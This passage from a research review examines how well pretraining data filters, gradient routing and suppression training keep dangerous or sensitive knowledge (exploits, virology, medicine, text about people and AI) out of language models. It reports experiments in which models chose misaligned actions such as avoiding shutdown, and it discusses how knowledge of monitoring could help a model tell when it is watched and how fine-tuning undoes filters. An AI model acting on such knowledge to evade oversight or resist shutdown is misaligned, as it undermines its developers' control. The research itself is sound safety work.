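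K3.1 Pro then scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. A model can't write a working exploit by guessing, so chance adds little to these scores. The filtered model kept about 90% of the unfiltered one's score, but its failure rate was twice as high, at 19% versus 9.5%. It still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

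The company reported these figures itself, and nobody outside it had verified them at the time of the launch. Metro Libre reports that the weights became available in November. Outsiders can use them to test the filtered model, but would also need the unfiltered version to check the difference. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report.

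The comparison does not test pretraining filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. K3 had already finished pretraining, so the filter could affect only what the later stages added. K3 also had some hacking skill before the filter was applied. NIST, the US standards agency, estimated K3's cyber capability from ExploitBench, a set of 41 exploit-development tasks. Rathi and Radford's filter was about ten times less effective when they switched it on partway through training, so a modest effect from such a late filter is not surprising.

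Removing reinforcement learning tasks also differs from removing text, because it takes away practice at using knowledge but may leave the knowledge itself. Moonshot changed both stages at once, so the scores can't show how much each contributed. The published accounts also don't give the filter's recall or the amount of material removed, and the result can't be placed on a dose-response curve without them.

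The 81.0% is still a reason for caution about filtering subjects that overlap with useful skills. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find errors and run long tasks has most of what it needs to exploit a vulnerability. Moonshot deliberately kept those skills, and K3.1 Pro's remaining ability may come more from them than from any hacking material the filter missed.

### Whether scale pays for a strict filter

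Rathi and Radford expect a sufficiently large model to recover its general abilities from whatever text a strict filter leaves. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* suggests that the removed text becomes more valuable as models grow. Its experiments were on quality filters, which discard pages that look repetitive or badly written, or are not in English.

The researchers sampled about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They applied five filters of varying strictness, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample. They trained models of several sizes on each filtered version and on the whole sample, repeating the text many times if necessary. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the whole sample seemed unlikely ever to outperform those trained on four of the five filtered versions. At 330 million parameters and above, they outperformed those trained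 on any of the five after enough training.

The advantage of unfiltered text took longer to appear in a larger corpus. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670 million tokens before unfiltered text beat text from a common filter that keeps 13% of the data. It needed three passes through a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. By extending these trends to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at around 10^30 arithmetic operations of training, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs. They expect quality filtering to remain important as long as compute is the bottleneck.

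Rathi and Radford had enough text for their experiments. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for this kind of training, their largest model needed 36 billion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion. The strictest quality filter in the Common Crawl experiments, applied to the full archive, leaves about 3.8 trillion, so a developer would have to repeat that text about five times. A subject filter would remove more text and require more repetition, and models learn less from text each time it is repeated. The claim that large models tolerate strict filtering is therefore strongest when fresh text can replace what the filter removes.

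The amount of harm measured for quality filters doesn't carry over to subject filters. The mildest quality filter in these experiments removed half the text, while the strictest document filter in Glarou and Jaggi's study removed a fifth. However, a page removed by a subject filter is probably worth more than the average page removed by a quality filter. The quality-filter experiments also measured loss on general text, so they provide no direct evidence about dangerous knowledge.

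The researchers added extra web documents to the sample after shuffling the words in each one. These documents made the 15-million-parameter model worse, but with enough training they made the 330-million-parameter model better, except at the largest amount tested. The researchers' explanation is that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, and a large enough model can learn from that. A large model may likewise learn more than a small one from the fragments that a filter leaves behind.

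The researchers also analyse a simple linear model that predicts outputs for several kinds of text at once. It has room for r patterns, and the lowest loss it can reach is

minimum loss = σ²(r+1) + … + σ²(ρ) + noise

where σ² is how much each pattern matters to the loss, in descending order, and ρ is the number of patterns. A model with too little room learns the most important patterns and gives up the rest. If the kinds of text are entirely separate, a pattern's σ² is proportional to how common its text is.

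They use this result to explain why large models tolerate junk, but it could also explain why filtering would weaken as models grow. A filter with 98% recall makes text on the target domain about fifty times rarer, which moves its patterns so far down the list that only a large model would have room for them. However, the analysis assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show whether a large model could learn from a few thousand surviving documents.

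### An experiment that would settle the direction

The experiment would train filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, such as 500 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest would train on 600 billion tokens and take just under five times the compute of one of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter runs. The unfiltered series should also include much smaller models, so that the equivalent size can always be found without extrapolation.

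The target domain should be one that the experimenters can remove completely, such as an invented field of science described only in documents they have written. At each size, they would train on three versions of the filtered corpus:

- one with no target documents at all
- one with a fixed number of target documents, say 1,000, at every model size
- one with a fixed share of the target documents, as a filter with constant recall would leave

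The model trained with no target documents shows how much a model of that size can infer from ordinary text. Subtracting its performance from that of the models trained with 1,000 target documents and with a fixed share of them gives the effect of the residual text. If the benefit from 1,000 documents grows with model size, larger models learn more from the same missed documents, and the filter's recall has to rise with scale to keep knowledge constant. If that benefit stays flat but the benefit from a fixed share grows, the growth comes from the increasing number of missed documents.

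If the models with no target documents improve as much as the others, better filter recall would not help, and the developer would have to remove neighbouring subjects too or rely on other safeguards. The experimenters should measure loss at every size, and at the larger sizes add tasks that require several facts from the invented field. They should also repeat the 30-billion-parameter runs on a corpus small enough to need several passes, because the largest models are most likely to run out of fresh text.

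## Training methods that tolerate mislabelled text

If larger models learn more from the text a filter misses, a developer may have to change how the model trains on that text. Gradient routing, the method behind the containment view, leaves missed text in the corpus and tries to control where the network stores what it learns. Glarou and Jaggi instead train the model against the target domain while it learns everything else. A test of either method should measure how much its performance worsens as the share of missed text grows.

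### Where the unlabelled text goes

Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to some layers of a language model before training, to set aside part of the model for the target domain. Whenever the model trains on selected tokens in labelled target text, they reduce how much the original neurons in those layers learn, so the new neurons do most of the learning. Afterwards they delete the new neurons and train the model briefly on retained text to repair the damage.

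Unlabelled target text can still update the whole network, so the method relies on absorption, the tendency of such text to update mostly the set-aside part. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the set-aside neurons also being active when the model reads unlabelled target text. The model therefore already predicts that text fairly well, and the other neurons have little error left to correct.

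A comparison with an older method, DEMix, supports this explanation. DEMix has a separate module for each domain and runs only one at a time, so it predicts unlabelled target text using only the module for retained text. Deleting DEMix's target module worked only when every target document had a label.

Cloud and colleagues compared these methods in a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The target domain was any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data. They hid the labels of some target stories and treated them as retained text. With every label in place, filtering best resisted later retraining on 64 target stories. When any labels were missing, routing removed more of the target domain than filtering, both before and after that retraining. But routing made the model worse on retained stories, in proportion to the amount of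 text routed.

Routing can be imprecise. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the neurons set aside for them raised the loss by 1.69 on papers about biological threats and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so those neurons held much more than virology. After brief retraining on web text and then training on two of the papers, the model's loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the papers and 0.03 above it on web text. Some virology was therefore harder to recover than general ability, but the gap was small.

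### How much leaks out

Shilov and colleagues changed the method to reduce this damage. They still compute the full gradient for labelled target text, but apply it only to the set-aside parameters. When the model reads text that is confidently labelled as retained, they switch those parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the parameters.

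They measured leakage on their English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish again as the target. Their largest model for this test had 64 million parameters and trained on 1.2 billion tokens. In each layer, they set aside 64 of 2,048 neurons and one of 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens. They hid the labels on some of the Spanish stories. With 20% of the labels hidden, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 965,000, so leakage was about 0.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% when they hid up to 40% of the labels.

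We can convert leakage into the recall that an ordinary filter would need to do equally well:

equivalent recall = 1 − missed share × leakage

In this experiment, a classifier that missed 20% of the target text was enough to match an ordinary filter that caught about 99.9% of it. With 40% missed and 2% leakage, the result matched an ordinary filter that caught 99.2%.

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although the number of set-aside heads and neurons stayed the same. This is the best evidence that routing improves with scale, but the largest of these models is about 28 times smaller than Rathi and Radford's largest. Spanish is also easy to tell apart from English because many of its tokens rarely appear in English text. Virology shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology, so the set-aside neurons may not absorb unlabelled virology text as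 readily.

Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target domain. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and each article got only one, so an article about medicine could contain a lot of biology without a biology label. They compared routing with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match each model's loss. A negative figure means it would need more.

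| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient routing | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The biology figures correspond to compute slowdowns of about 20, 25 and 100 times, though rounding makes the last one very approximate. The strict filter removed little extra biology for the harm it did to related subjects. Routing removed more biology than either filter and did less harm to related subjects than the strict one. Its penalty on general subjects is 5% in this analysis and 6% elsewhere in the paper. The filtered models did better on general subjects than the unfiltered one because they were trained on more general text in place of the biology.

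The pattern was similar when the target was military topics, the only target in these tests outside science, code, languages and children's stories.

Routing made biology about as hard to relearn as strict filtering did. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of half biology, half other text until it matched the unfiltered model's biology loss. The routed model needed 92 million biology tokens, the strictly filtered one 92 million and the weakly filtered one 85 million. A model whose biology knowledge they had suppressed after training needed only 13 million. But the routed model's biology loss fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's. They take this to mean that routing had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

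### Removable modules for several subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method that adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer for each target domain. A developer can delete a module to remove a subject, or keep it for users with a legitimate need. With four modules, one training run gives sixteen combinations, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

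Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, written for general readers, says that only the virology module learns from virology text while the general-purpose parameters stay frozen. In the experiments on real text, however, the general parameters also learned from about half of the labelled target batches, because freezing them completely made the model worse at the subjects it was meant to keep. But the more often the general parameters learn from these batches, the more of the target subject remains in the model after the module is removed.

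The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and the removal held up equally well after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of that subject. The researchers labelled text by its source, so the virology data consisted of papers from a biomedical archive, and a web page about viruses counted as general text. Even the experiments with "complete" labels therefore probably included some unlabelled virology.

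The test with half of the labels missing used a 400-million-parameter model. It measured the compute ratio, which is the share of its training that an unfiltered model needs to match the loss of the model being tested. On the target domains, the ratio was 0.85 for the filtered model and 0.60 for the routed model. Leaving half of the target text in the corpus therefore undid most of the filter's benefit, while the routed model remained well behind the unfiltered one. On general text, the routed model scored 0.96, slightly below the filtered model's 0.99.

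A model learns to predict much of any subject from general text, so a ratio of 0.60 does not necessarily mean heavy leakage. In an earlier experiment on children's stories, a model trained without a certain topic still had a ratio of 0.65 on it.

The researchers also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but only with every label in place. As model size increased, the filtered and routed models fell further behind the unfiltered one on the removed subjects. According to the blog post that accompanies *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms. This matches the inference from Rathi and Radford's slowdowns in the previous section. The missing-label test used a single model size, so it doesn't show whether routing's advantage grows with scale.

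The blog post also does not settle how well the method handles labelling errors that aren't random. A classifier that misses every forum post about a subject is a harder test than one that misses a random half of all text about it, because the set-aside module may never learn to recognise the forum posts. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

### Training against the target domain

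Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, combines their strictest document filter, the 20% cut, with training against the most medical quarter of the removed text. After every 50 steps of normal training, DETER takes one step in the opposite direction on this text, to make the model worse at predicting it. This adds about 2% to the number of training steps.

To test how hard the suppression was to undo, they used the same medical fine-tuning attack as before, training and testing on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. For comparison, they also suppressed the filtered models' medical knowledge after pretraining. The table gives the number of tokens, in millions, that each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss.

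| Parameters | Filter only | Filter, then suppression after pretraining | Filter and DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, restoring a model trained with DETER took about 20 times as much medical text as restoring one trained with filtering alone. DETER's loss on general text was only slightly higher, but its loss on biology exam answers rose more, by 0.59 compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. The amount of medical text needed after filtering alone fell slightly, even in absolute terms, as the models became nine times larger.

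All of these amounts are tiny. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.010% of the model's pretraining text, and 0.10 million tokens would fill about 85 documents of the average length in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus. This does not necessarily mean that a filter must leave fewer than 85 medical documents in the corpus.

The filtered model's pretraining contradicts that conclusion. With the 1% miss rate and 9% medical share given earlier, the model read roughly 20 million tokens of medical documents that the filter missed. That is about 200 times as much as it later needed to catch up with the unfiltered model, yet it ended pretraining far behind.

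Several things probably explain why the later text had so much more effect. The fine-tuning text was all medical and came immediately before the test. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest, as an attacker would. The missed documents were spread thinly through pretraining and were presumably among the least medical. Some of the improvement probably came from learning how research papers are written, because the fine-tuning text and the test both came from PubMed, while pretraining used educational web pages.

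Shilov and colleagues' relearning figures are about 900 times larger, for models a quarter of the size. Their corpus held about 137 million biology tokens, so their filtered model needed further training on about two thirds that much biology text to catch up. The amount of relearning needed evidently depends heavily on the test text and the attack, and we can't use it to compare methods across studies or to decide how many documents a filter may miss. It does show how little training someone with access to the model's parameters would need to undo a filter.

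Fine-tuning the DETER model until it matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed did not fully undo DETER. Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, or about 16 million tokens for the largest model. The DETER model still answered medical questions worse than the model trained with filtering alone.

If DETER's classifier misses a medical document, the model learns medicine from it, and DETER doesn't train against it. Suppression can then counteract the missed document only if the effects of suppression extend beyond the documents DETER trains against. If the classifier gives a harmless document a very high score, that also damages the model, because DETER trains against that document.

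DETER's effects spread somewhat beyond the suppression text, raising the loss on PubMed papers and medical exam answers. Glarou and Jaggi also trained a 113-million-parameter model with suppression but no filtering, so all the medical text stayed in the corpus. This model was harder to restore than an unfiltered model trained without suppression, but combining suppression with filtering worked much better for the same harm to general ability. They suspect that a larger model trained on unfiltered text might have enough capacity to learn the medicine despite the suppression. They did not vary the quality of the classifier, so they did not measure how DETER's advantage changes as the filter misses more.

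### How fast each method worsens

The first few errors hurt filtering most, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments on medicine. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments on stories, the filtered model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a small share of Spanish stories got through. Routing declined more slowly, and on specialist text it still clearly outperformed filtering when half the labels were missing.

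In Shilov and colleagues' grid of missed and wrongly flagged stories, mentioned earlier, routing nearly always removed more Spanish than filtering unless the classifier caught all of it. The advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of it. But in most of these settings the routed models were worse at English. This loss was largest when the classifier was most accurate, which is also when a developer would gain the least from routing.

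No published experiment compares routing with DETER, and Glarou and Jaggi leave that comparison to future work. It would require training filtered, routed and suppressed models on the same corpus with the same labels, and raising the share of missed text in steps. At each step, some models should have labels missing at random, and others should lack every label for one kind of document or one branch of the subject. Testing only random gaps would favour routing if it copes well with them but not with the gaps that real classifiers leave.

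The filtered models should also get as much extra compute as the other methods use, to spend on better labels. Routing carried a compute penalty of about 5% on general subjects in Shilov and colleagues' model, compared with the 2.6% estimated earlier for running a small classifier over an entire corpus. If the extra compute raised recall enough, filtering could still need less compute to reach the same level of protection.

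## Residual text about people and about AI

Like filters, gradient routing and DETER need a classifier that recognises much of the target domain. Medicine has a distinctive vocabulary and a rough boundary, but a developer who wanted a model to know little about human psychology, or about AI systems, would first have to decide which text counts as being about that subject. One research group has filtered out text about AI and measured how the model's behaviour changed. No published experiment has done the same for text about people.

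### Why keep a model from understanding people

Much safety research tries to give AI systems good "human models" so that they can work out what people want. A human model is roughly anything an AI system learns about what people want or how they think. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argue that researchers should also look for safe designs that do without human models.

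Their main reason is that human models make a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network, and people inspect the design before building it. A system that knows what people find convincing can make a bad design look good. The chance that a design is good, given that it looks good, is

g × a ÷ (g × a + (1 − g) × b)

where g is the share of designs that are good, a is the chance that a good design convinces the inspectors, and b is the chance that a bad one does. If half the designs are good, a is 90% and b is 10%, a convincing design is good 90% of the time. If knowledge of people raises b to 60%, that falls to 60%. (These numbers are invented.) Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the material, whose high score is then weaker evidence of knowledge.

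Avoiding human models would reduce this problem but not remove it, because developers who keep fixing a system until they like its output will also tend to select output that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker.

Bugs are another concern. A flipped sign in the objective of a puzzle-solving system might do little harm, but in a system built to satisfy human preferences, it could make the system work against those preferences. A system that understands people well is also close to one that can manipulate them or hide its activity from them. And if a system cares about people's values, others can threaten those values to get what they want from it. Two more speculative arguments are that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own.

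One reply is that people can hardly oversee a system's reasoning without the system learning about them, and that this oversight may do more for safety than keeping the system ignorant of people would. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system without human models would be hard to put to use, because explicit instructions usually leave out things people care about. They don't consider their arguments decisive.

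Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that developers should model people either very well or not at all. This is a problem for filtering, because a filter that misses some text would probably produce a model with a crude understanding of people. They did not propose filtering. They suggested that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people.

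The reasons for keeping a model ignorant of AI are more specific. Researchers have suggested removing stories about misbehaving AI and papers on how an AI could deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining* adds that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model infer when someone is watching.

### What a classifier could remove

Text about people includes psychology textbooks, advice columns and accounts of family arguments. A classifier can find much of this because people are the main subject.

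People wrote nearly all of the corpus, so removing all text by people would leave almost nothing. A classifier could pick out the most personal pages, such as diaries and arguments in comment sections, but a model would still learn something about people from the rest. The author of a page about plumbing, for example, judged what the reader already knew and what would surprise them, and perhaps got annoyed while writing. A model lowers its loss by predicting how these judgments and moods affect the text.

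Other text carries information about people without mentioning them. A bus timetable with extra services at eight in the morning implies that many people start work around then. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever designed them. A topic classifier would not flag a timetable or a puzzle. The experiments on inference from hints suggested that a model may be able to infer some of what such text implies, though not reliably.

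A filter can remove medicine and leave a large retained domain, because a model can learn to predict pages about plumbing or football without knowing any medicine. For people in the broad sense, the retained domain and the target domain are almost the same text. Filtering single tokens doesn't help either, because no boundary separates the tokens that reflect a human author from the rest.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how much web text falls into the categories a classifier could remove. They cleaned a sample of Common Crawl down to 200 billion tokens and sorted the pages into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. They had a large language model label about 80,000 pages, then trained small classifiers on those labels to sort the rest.

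"Social Life", which covers family, friends, relationships and community, made up 4.8% of the corpus. Each page was labeled with only its most prominent topic, so this figure excludes much of the text about people. Entertainment, which includes celebrities, made up 8.1%, politics 7.9%, literature 4.9%, religion 4.8%, and crime and law 3.1%. With Social Life, these topics made up about a third of the corpus. Among the formats, personal blogs made up 22.9% and comment sections 8.3%, so in almost a third of the corpus people were writing in their own voice.

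The shares depend heavily on how a developer selects text. When Wettig and colleagues kept only the pages that scored highest on the educational quality filter behind FineWeb-Edu, Social Life fell to 1.3%. With the filter from DCLM, a project that builds general-purpose web corpora, it stayed at 4.4%, and comment sections rose to 12.4%. A developer who wanted less text about people could start by choosing educational pages, though personal blogs still made up 16.2% after the FineWeb-Edu filter.

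None of the 24 topics is specific to psychology or AI. Mental health falls under health (6.5%), and pages about AI are presumably spread across science and technology (4.1%), software, and several other topics.

The closest thing to a count of documents that mention AI comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, which describes a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of the documents in its pretraining corpus. Some terms, including "OpenAI", "Skynet" and "transformer", were enough on their own to remove a document. Otherwise, a document was removed only if it contained both a word for an intelligent machine or other non-human entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "dangerous" or "kills".

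A single term anywhere in a document can trigger the first rule, so the blocklist catches many passing mentions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' list requires two terms. This lowers precision, which the researchers accepted. Their matching ignores capitalization, so "transformer" should also remove pages about electrical equipment, and "LLM" should remove pages about law degrees. The second rule, which accounted for most of the flagged documents, would also remove a review of a robot vacuum cleaner that mentions a dangerous staircase. The true share of documents about AI is therefore probably well below 9.30%, although it may be higher in more recent crawls.

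Some text is also written by AI. If a chatbot writes a page about gardening that doesn't mention AI, the blocklist would keep it, but the page still shows a model how chatbots write.

### How much text would get through

The residual formula gives rough figures for both subjects. The table assumes 400 million documents and 98% recall, as in the earlier examples. The topic shares come from Wettig and colleagues, who measured them in tokens, but the table treats them as shares of documents. The 9.3% comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, and the 2% is an assumption.

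| What the filter targets | Share of corpus | Documents left | Share of corpus left | Recall needed to leave 0.025% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents mainly about AI | 2% (assumed) | 160,000 | 0.04% | 98.75% |
| All documents the AI blocklist flags | 9.3% | 744,000 | 0.19% | 99.73% |
| Social Life pages | 4.8% | 384,000 | 0.10% | 99.48% |
| Social Life and the five related topics | 33.6% | 2.7 million | 0.67% | 99.93% |

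The reference point in the last column is the share of French text in GPT-2's corpus (0.025%), from which the model may have learned some French. Learning a language is only loosely comparable to learning about people or AI, so 0.025% is not a safe limit. But with 98% recall, all four filters would leave a larger share than this, and the broadest would leave nearly as large a share as the non-English text in RoBERTa's corpus (0.78%).

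Existing classifiers may not reach 98%. Wettig and colleagues' topic classifier agreed with the large model on 93.5% of the pages where the large model was confident, and on 87.1% in the worst category. A filter that caught 93.5% of Social Life pages would leave about 1.2 million of them. A developer could lower the threshold, but pages about relationships overlap with pages about work, sport and fiction, so the filter would soon start removing those too.

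For text about AI, *Alignment Pretraining* tested its blocklist's recall on 529 documents that the researchers had labelled. They designed the list to catch all 230 that depicted AI or other intelligent non-human entities in conflict with people. Even if it did, and the 230 were a random sample, its miss rate could still be as high as 1.3%, which would leave about 100,000 of the corpus's 8 million documents about AI. The 230 were also easier to catch than a random sample, because many came from forums and collections devoted to AI safety, and the researchers used them to design the list.

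These calculations cover only text about people and AI. If the aim is a model that doesn't understand people at all, text by people also belongs in the target domain. Nearly all of the corpus would then be on target, and the filter would have to delete the whole corpus to be strict enough.

### What different amounts of AI text do to behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* is the only experiment here that varied the amount of text about AI in pretraining. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of richer text in a stage they call midtraining. For one model, they replaced the blocklisted documents with repeats of other documents. They trained two others on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

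They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. One was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's interests but went against its developers' intentions, for example by avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column but not those in the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
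| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, but the filtered model still chose the misaligned action in 22% to 31% of cases. Some of these choices could come from AI text that the filter missed. But a model with no idea how an AI behaves could also choose the misaligned action, for example by following how people behave in similar situations or by guessing, which would give a rate of 50%. The remaining rate is therefore not a measure of residual text.

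Adding about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about badly behaved AI changed behaviour less than removing the ordinary text about AI, and made no difference in scenarios the synthetic documents did not cover. The effect of AI text on behaviour may already level off at the amount found on the web. If so, a filter would have to remove most of that text to change behaviour much. However, the synthetic documents may teach less than natural ones, and the filter also removed some documents unrelated to AI.

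The experiment has no models trained with intermediate levels of filtering, so it can't show how much text would have to survive the filter to undo its effect. Each condition also has only one training run.

One variant added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI only at the end of base training, using about 500 million tokens, roughly a tenth of the amount in the main experiment. After later safety training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. Because a smaller amount of text added late gave a similar result, a developer who wants to keep AI text from affecting behaviour should probably filter the late stages most strictly. The same blocklist flagged 7.88% of the midtraining documents.

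The documents a developer adds may matter more than the text a filter misses. Combining filtering with documents about well-behaved AI worked only slightly better than using those documents alone, and the difference largely disappeared after safety training. The researchers suspect that the filtered model was trained on too little text about high-stakes choices to recognise what was wrong with the harmful ones. But adding these documents teaches a model a great deal about AI, so a developer who wants the model to be ignorant of AI can't use this approach.

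The filter did little measurable harm to general ability. After safety training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one. Text about AI seems easier to separate from the rest of the web than text about people, at least when a developer can accept removing a tenth of the corpus.

### Models that have read only old text

Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a certain date. These models are a useful comparison because their makers are trying to remove a very broad subject, everything that happened after the cutoff. Most documents also have a publication date, which is a better label for filtering than any topic classifier provides. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a Polish corpus of this kind, lists several of the other projects.

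| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | Before 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| Mr. Chatterbox | About 340 million | About 2.9 billion | End of 1899 |

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest of these in *Introducing talkie*. They collected books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions, and trained a classifier to remove documents containing phrases typical of later periods. Later facts still got through. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal, although he was not elected until 1932. It also gave some correct details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

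Levine and colleagues name several routes for such leaks. Some modern documents are misdated, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages can also insert facts that were never on the page, so the researchers avoided it.

The leaked knowledge was patchy. The model dated two of the three New Deal laws it listed to 1935, but Congress passed them in 1933. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the same model produced text doubting that there would be a second world war. The model had evidently learned fragments about the war but no consistent account of it.

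Levine and colleagues measured how well talkie could predict nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It predicted events after 1930 less well, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, which suggests that the filter worked overall. But talkie's answers to specific questions showed that the filter had failed on some of the best-known facts. A filter for text about people or AI could likewise look successful if researchers measured only average loss.

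The facts that got through the filter are among the most widely repeated of the twentieth century, which fits the finding that models learn common facts first. If one token in 10,000 came from after the cutoff (an assumed figure), talkie would have trained on 26 million such tokens, or about 22,000 documents of average web length. Levine and colleagues don't report an estimate of how much later text remained, so the result can't be placed on a dose-response curve.

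An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters had learned about Roosevelt and the New Deal, and the version with 13 billion had also learned about the war and its aftermath. We would expect this if larger models learn more from the same leaked text, but the two versions may not have been trained on the same data.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports similar trouble with TypewriterLM. Its researchers filtered their largest source by the main date of each publication, so later volumes of a journal that began before 1913 could get through. One wrong date could therefore let in many documents at once, a systematic error that random label noise doesn't capture. They consider leaked facts easier to find than leaked social values, because detecting a value requires eliciting a particular response from the model and judging it. Leaked knowledge of psychology would be more like the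 values. A test could ask for the definition of a cognitive bias, but it is much harder to test whether a model has a general sense of what makes people angry.

The programmer Simon Willison relays the claim that Mr. Chatterbox was trained on nothing written after 1899. The claim describes what the model's maker put into the corpus, and experience with the larger models suggests checking it by testing whether the model's output contains later information.

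Training on old text could keep knowledge of AI out of a model more thoroughly than a blocklist, because documents from before 1931 can't discuss AI, apart from fiction about mechanical men. But the drawbacks are large. On standard tests, talkie did worse than a model of the same design that Levine and colleagues trained on modern web text, even without the questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered. The two did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic. When given worked examples in a modern programming language, models trained on old text could solve only problems that needed a single line or a small change to an example.

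Later training can also reintroduce modern text. Levine and colleagues wrote talkie's first chat examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, but then used Claude, a modern AI model, to judge its answers and converse with it. They acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour, and after this training the smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. A developer who filtered AI text out of pretraining and then used an AI assistant to train the model would face the same problem.

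All of these models learn about people from their training text. Nineteenth-century novels, letters to newspapers and court records are full of human motives, and changing the cutoff date doesn't remove that material.

### Which findings carry over

The findings on biology probably apply best to technical knowledge about people and AI. Named cognitive biases, the methods of a psychological experiment, and the details of a monitoring system have distinctive terms and appear in a limited number of documents, as virology does. If the comparison holds, a strict filter could leave tens of thousands of such documents in the training data and still prevent a model with a few billion parameters from learning most of the details. A fact that a model could learn from one repeated statement, such as the name of a particular safety test, is more like the planted facts and triggers, and a few hundred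 documents might be enough to teach it.

The evidence on narrow subjects is a poor guide to tendencies, such as what a model learns about how an AI should behave. As with toxicity, removing the obvious source reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it, so a filter's recall is a weak predictor of the model's behaviour.

The findings on narrow subjects hardly apply to a general understanding of people, because a filter can separate those subjects from the retained domain. Making a model worse at predicting people would make it worse at predicting nearly all text. Gradient routing has the same problem, since almost the whole corpus would count as target text.

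No published experiment has measured a threshold for text about people, either as a number of documents or as a share of the corpus. For text about AI, experiments have measured only the effects of keeping the ordinary amount and of removing nearly all of it. Until someone trains models on several intermediate amounts of text about people, any residual share a developer chooses for such text is a guess.

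## Setting a safe residual level from measured curves

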